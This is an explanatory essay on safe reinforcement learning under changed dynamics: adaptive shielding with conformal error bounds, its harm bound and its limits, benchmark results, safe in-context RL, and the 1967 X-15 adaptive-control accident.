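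The tests of ADAPT were all in simulation. On a car facing hills, steering errors, noise or altered steering strength, it reduced the cost of an episode by a factor of 1.5 to 5 compared with the original policy alone. When the starting policy had been trained on varied dynamics, ADAPT did slightly worse on the parameter errors covered in training but much better on hills and control errors, which training hadn't covered. The paper recommends combining the two approaches, since varied training handles the differences that were foreseen and tracking corrects the rest.

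### How adaptive shielding works

A shield checks a policy's actions and replaces those that look unsafe. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues built one that changes its predictions as it learns about the instance. It relies on a function encoder, which predicts the next state as

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are shared across instances and only the coefficients $b_i$ vary, as in Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's model. The program finds the coefficients that best fit the transitions observed so far, and the policy also receives them as its estimate of the dynamics.

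Let $\nu$ be the safety margin in a state, such as the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus the minimum safe distance. At each step:

1. The program checks whether $\nu$ is already large enough that no single action could cause a violation. If so, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, between 5 and 50 in the experiments.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each one.
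4. The program calculates a safety score by subtracting an allowance for prediction error from the predicted safety margin:

$$\text{score}(a)=\nu(\hat s_{t+1})-2L_\nu\Gamma_t .$$

5. It chooses at random among the highest-scoring actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score anyway.

Here $\Gamma_t$ is an upper bound on the error in the predicted state, and $L_\nu$ is the most that $\nu$ can change per unit of error. The factor of 2 allows for errors in both the robot's position and the obstacle's. Suppose $L_\nu=1$ and the predicted safety margin is 0.3 metres. If $\Gamma_t=0.1$, the score is 0.1 and the action passes. If $\Gamma_t=0.2$, the score is −0.1 and the action fails, although the prediction hasn't changed.

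The program sets $\Gamma_t$ by conformal prediction, a way to turn past errors into an error limit for the next prediction. In its basic form, the program sorts $n$ earlier errors and takes the one at position

$$q=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

With 100 past errors and $\delta=0.02$, the limit is the second largest error. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has at most a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. This assumption fails within an episode because successive steps depend on each other, so the researchers use an adaptive version that adjusts the limit as new errors arrive.

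The training objective also includes an extra term, always between −1 and 0, that penalizes the policy for concentrating on actions with high long-term cost. The term is zero for policies that never cause harm, so it doesn't change which of them is best.

### The bound on harm

If the error limit fails with probability at most $\delta$, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues prove that the average cost satisfies

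$$\xi^\pi(s,z)\le\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the safety check. When some action passes, the probability of harm is at most $\delta$. When none does, the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1. If $\epsilon$ is the chance that no action passes, the two cases add up to $\delta(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon$, which is the same expression.

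With $\delta=0.02$, the bound is 2 per cent if a safe action is always available. It rises to 11.8 per cent if none is available on a tenth of the steps, and to 51 per cent if none is available on half of them. If none is ever available ($\bar\epsilon=1$), the bound is 100 per cent, which any policy satisfies because the cost never exceeds 1. The theorem doesn't determine $\bar\epsilon$ for a new instance, so it gives no useful limit until someone shows that safe actions will usually be available.

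Uncertainty about the dynamics can increase $\bar\epsilon$, because poor predictions make $\Gamma_t$ larger and fewer actions then pass the shield. The shield also usually looks only one or two steps ahead, which can increase $\bar\epsilon$ too. For example, a fast car may be safe on the next step but already too close to a wall to stop. By the time the shield detects the danger, every action leads to a crash.

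The proof also assumes that the error limit holds for the action the program takes. But choosing actions with high predicted safety tends to favour those whose safety the program has overestimated. A related problem appeared in the experiments, where large prediction errors sometimes made the scores a poor guide to which actions were safe.

### The margin for one instance and its first steps

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues collect prediction errors during the first 100 steps of each episode without applying the conformal margin, so the margin is missing when the program has the least information about its instance. Those steps are a tenth of a 1,000-step robot episode. In the simulated HIV treatment they would last 500 days, half of the treatment, and Yang and colleagues' 2D navigation episodes would end before the margin was applied.

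A shorter waiting period wouldn't completely solve the problem. With $\delta=0.02$, the basic formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of past errors until the list has at least 49 entries. Nine errors are enough for a 90 per cent limit, but a one-in-ten failure rate is hard to accept when a failure could be fatal.

The designer could instead calculate the limit from earlier patients or vehicles, so that it is available from the first step. Suppose 98 per cent of vehicles always stay within the limit and the other 2 per cent always exceed it. The limit then holds 98 per cent of the time on average, but it gives no protection to someone in one of the unusual vehicles, and the first few transitions may not reveal which kind of vehicle it is.

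Adaptive conformal prediction can widen the margin after an error exceeds it, provided the system survives the error. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the training data poorly cover extreme dynamics. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection and reporting how often it intervenes.

### How well the shield worked

The tests used two simulated robots on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. In training, the researchers multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. For the unfamiliar instances, they used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5, except that damping in the Circle task used only the higher range. They also added two hazards to every task but Circle, so most of the tests changed more than the dynamics. The researchers trained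 each method three times and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes.

The combined method kept a high return and a low rate of violations across the unfamiliar tasks. Two competing methods, CPO and Saute, also had few violations but earned less return, while the others varied widely. The result is more impressive because the competing methods received the true hidden parameters and the combined method didn't. But the comparison appears only as a plot, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

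They do give figures for the end of training, on familiar dynamics. The table compares RCPO, the algorithm their method builds on, with the combined method at four settings for the number of proposed actions. The cost rate is the percentage of steps with a violation.

| Task | RCPO return | RCPO cost rate | Combined return | Combined cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 16.4 | 2.50% | 12.8 to 16.4 | 1.96 to 2.34% |
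| Point robot, Button | 9.0 | 1.69% | 7.3 to 8.7 | 1.58 to 2.43% |
| Point robot, Push | 0.1 | 0.63% | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.51 to 0.90% |
| Point robot, Circle | 30.8 | 2.47% | 26.8 to 30.0 | 1.38 to 2.16% |
| Car robot, Goal | 15.6 | 2.23% | 13.2 to 15.7 | 1.84 to 2.65% |
| Car robot, Button | 5.7 | 1.89% | 4.9 to 5.5 | 1.52 to 1.99% |
| Car robot, Push | −0.1 | 0.60% | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.86% |
| Car robot, Circle | 11.8 | 1.58% | 11.1 to 11.6 | 1.28 to 1.88% |

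All four settings reduced the cost rate in only two of the eight tasks, and the number of proposed actions had no consistent effect. The benefit on familiar dynamics is therefore modest and depends on the settings. Each method was run three times, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

A cost rate of 2 per cent means about 20 violations in 1,000 steps. These robots can enter a hazard and carry on, so the benchmark measures how often they make recoverable mistakes. It provides little evidence of how well they would avoid states from which they could not recover.

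The shield adds little computation. The full safety check ran on about 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task. The combined method increased each episode's running time by 5 to 45 per cent, always by less than two seconds. All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers list physical robots as future work.

### Safe in-context reinforcement learning

Researchers have recently tried to build limits on harm into policies that adapt through their memory. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy that lets the user set how much harm it may do, called a cost budget. The policy adapts to new tasks, including some outside the training range. As its record of past interaction grows, it earns more reward and does less harm.

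That pattern is encouraging for a system that will run many times, but it also means that the policy is least safe at the beginning. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal as improving across episodes while staying within a safety budget. A policy that has only one episode must meet its budget in that episode, starting with an empty record. An adjustable budget could still be useful. A doctor could set it low for a frail patient without retraining the policy, provided the policy has learned to respect low budgets even before it has any evidence about the patient.

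### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane crashed, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a review by the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, describes it as the only aerospace flight accident in which crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The flight could not be restarted, and the aircraft's dynamics changed greatly as it climbed out of the dense atmosphere and fell back into it.

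According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control. Its heading slowly drifted, and then it went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin, helped by the aircraft's natural stability, but was now upside down in a dive at 4.7 times the speed of sound. As the air thickened, the adaptive control system made the aircraft oscillate, and the pitching grew worse before the aircraft broke up.

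The adaptive system adjusted its gain, which is how strongly the controls respond to an error. A simplified model shows why the wrong gain is dangerous. Suppose a correction changes the error $x$ by

$$x_{t+1}=(1-kg)\,x_t ,$$

where $k$ is the gain and $g$ is the effect of a control movement. In thin air with $g=0.1$, a gain of 10 removes the error in one step. If thicker air raises $g$ to 0.3 and the gain stays at 10, each correction reverses the error and doubles it. The real aircraft was far more complicated, but the example shows how a setting that suits one set of dynamics can make a system unstable under another.

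According to NASA, the adaptive system didn't start the accident, but it did cause the oscillation after Adams had recovered from the spin. Its share of the blame is harder to determine. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, an analysis of the aircraft's systems and flight control, notes that this was the only X-15 with both advanced pilot displays and adaptive control, so comparing it with the others can't separate the effects of the two. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, examines the role of human factors.

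The X-15 accident is weak evidence about learned policies, because the aircraft's adaptive system adjusted its gain by an engineered rule and had not learned to fly in simulation. It was also an early design. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe the adaptive systems NASA had flown as experimental or prototype equipment whose performance nobody had seriously tried to optimise.

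The accident shows that freezing a policy's weights wouldn't remove this kind of danger. A frozen policy with a changing dynamics estimate can also respond too strongly if the estimate still describes thin air when the aircraft has reached thick air. An adaptive shield might have the same problem, because its error limit would come from earlier transitions. And if the aircraft were already spinning or diving, the shield might have no safe action left to choose.
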